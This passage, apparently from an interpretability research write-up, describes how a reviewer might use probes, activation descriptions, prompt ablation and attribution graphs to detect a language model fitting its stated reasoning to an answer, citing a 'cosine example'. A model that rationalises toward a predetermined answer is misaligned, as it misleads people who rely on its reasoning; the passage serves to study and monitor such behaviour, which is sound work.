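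A reviewer could therefore use a probe to select suspicious traces, then read descriptions of their activations to find possible influences on the answer. If a possible influence is in the prompt, the reviewer can remove it and run the model repeatedly to see whether the answer changes. If it does, an attribution graph might show how the model fitted its reasoning to the answer, as one did in the cosine example.
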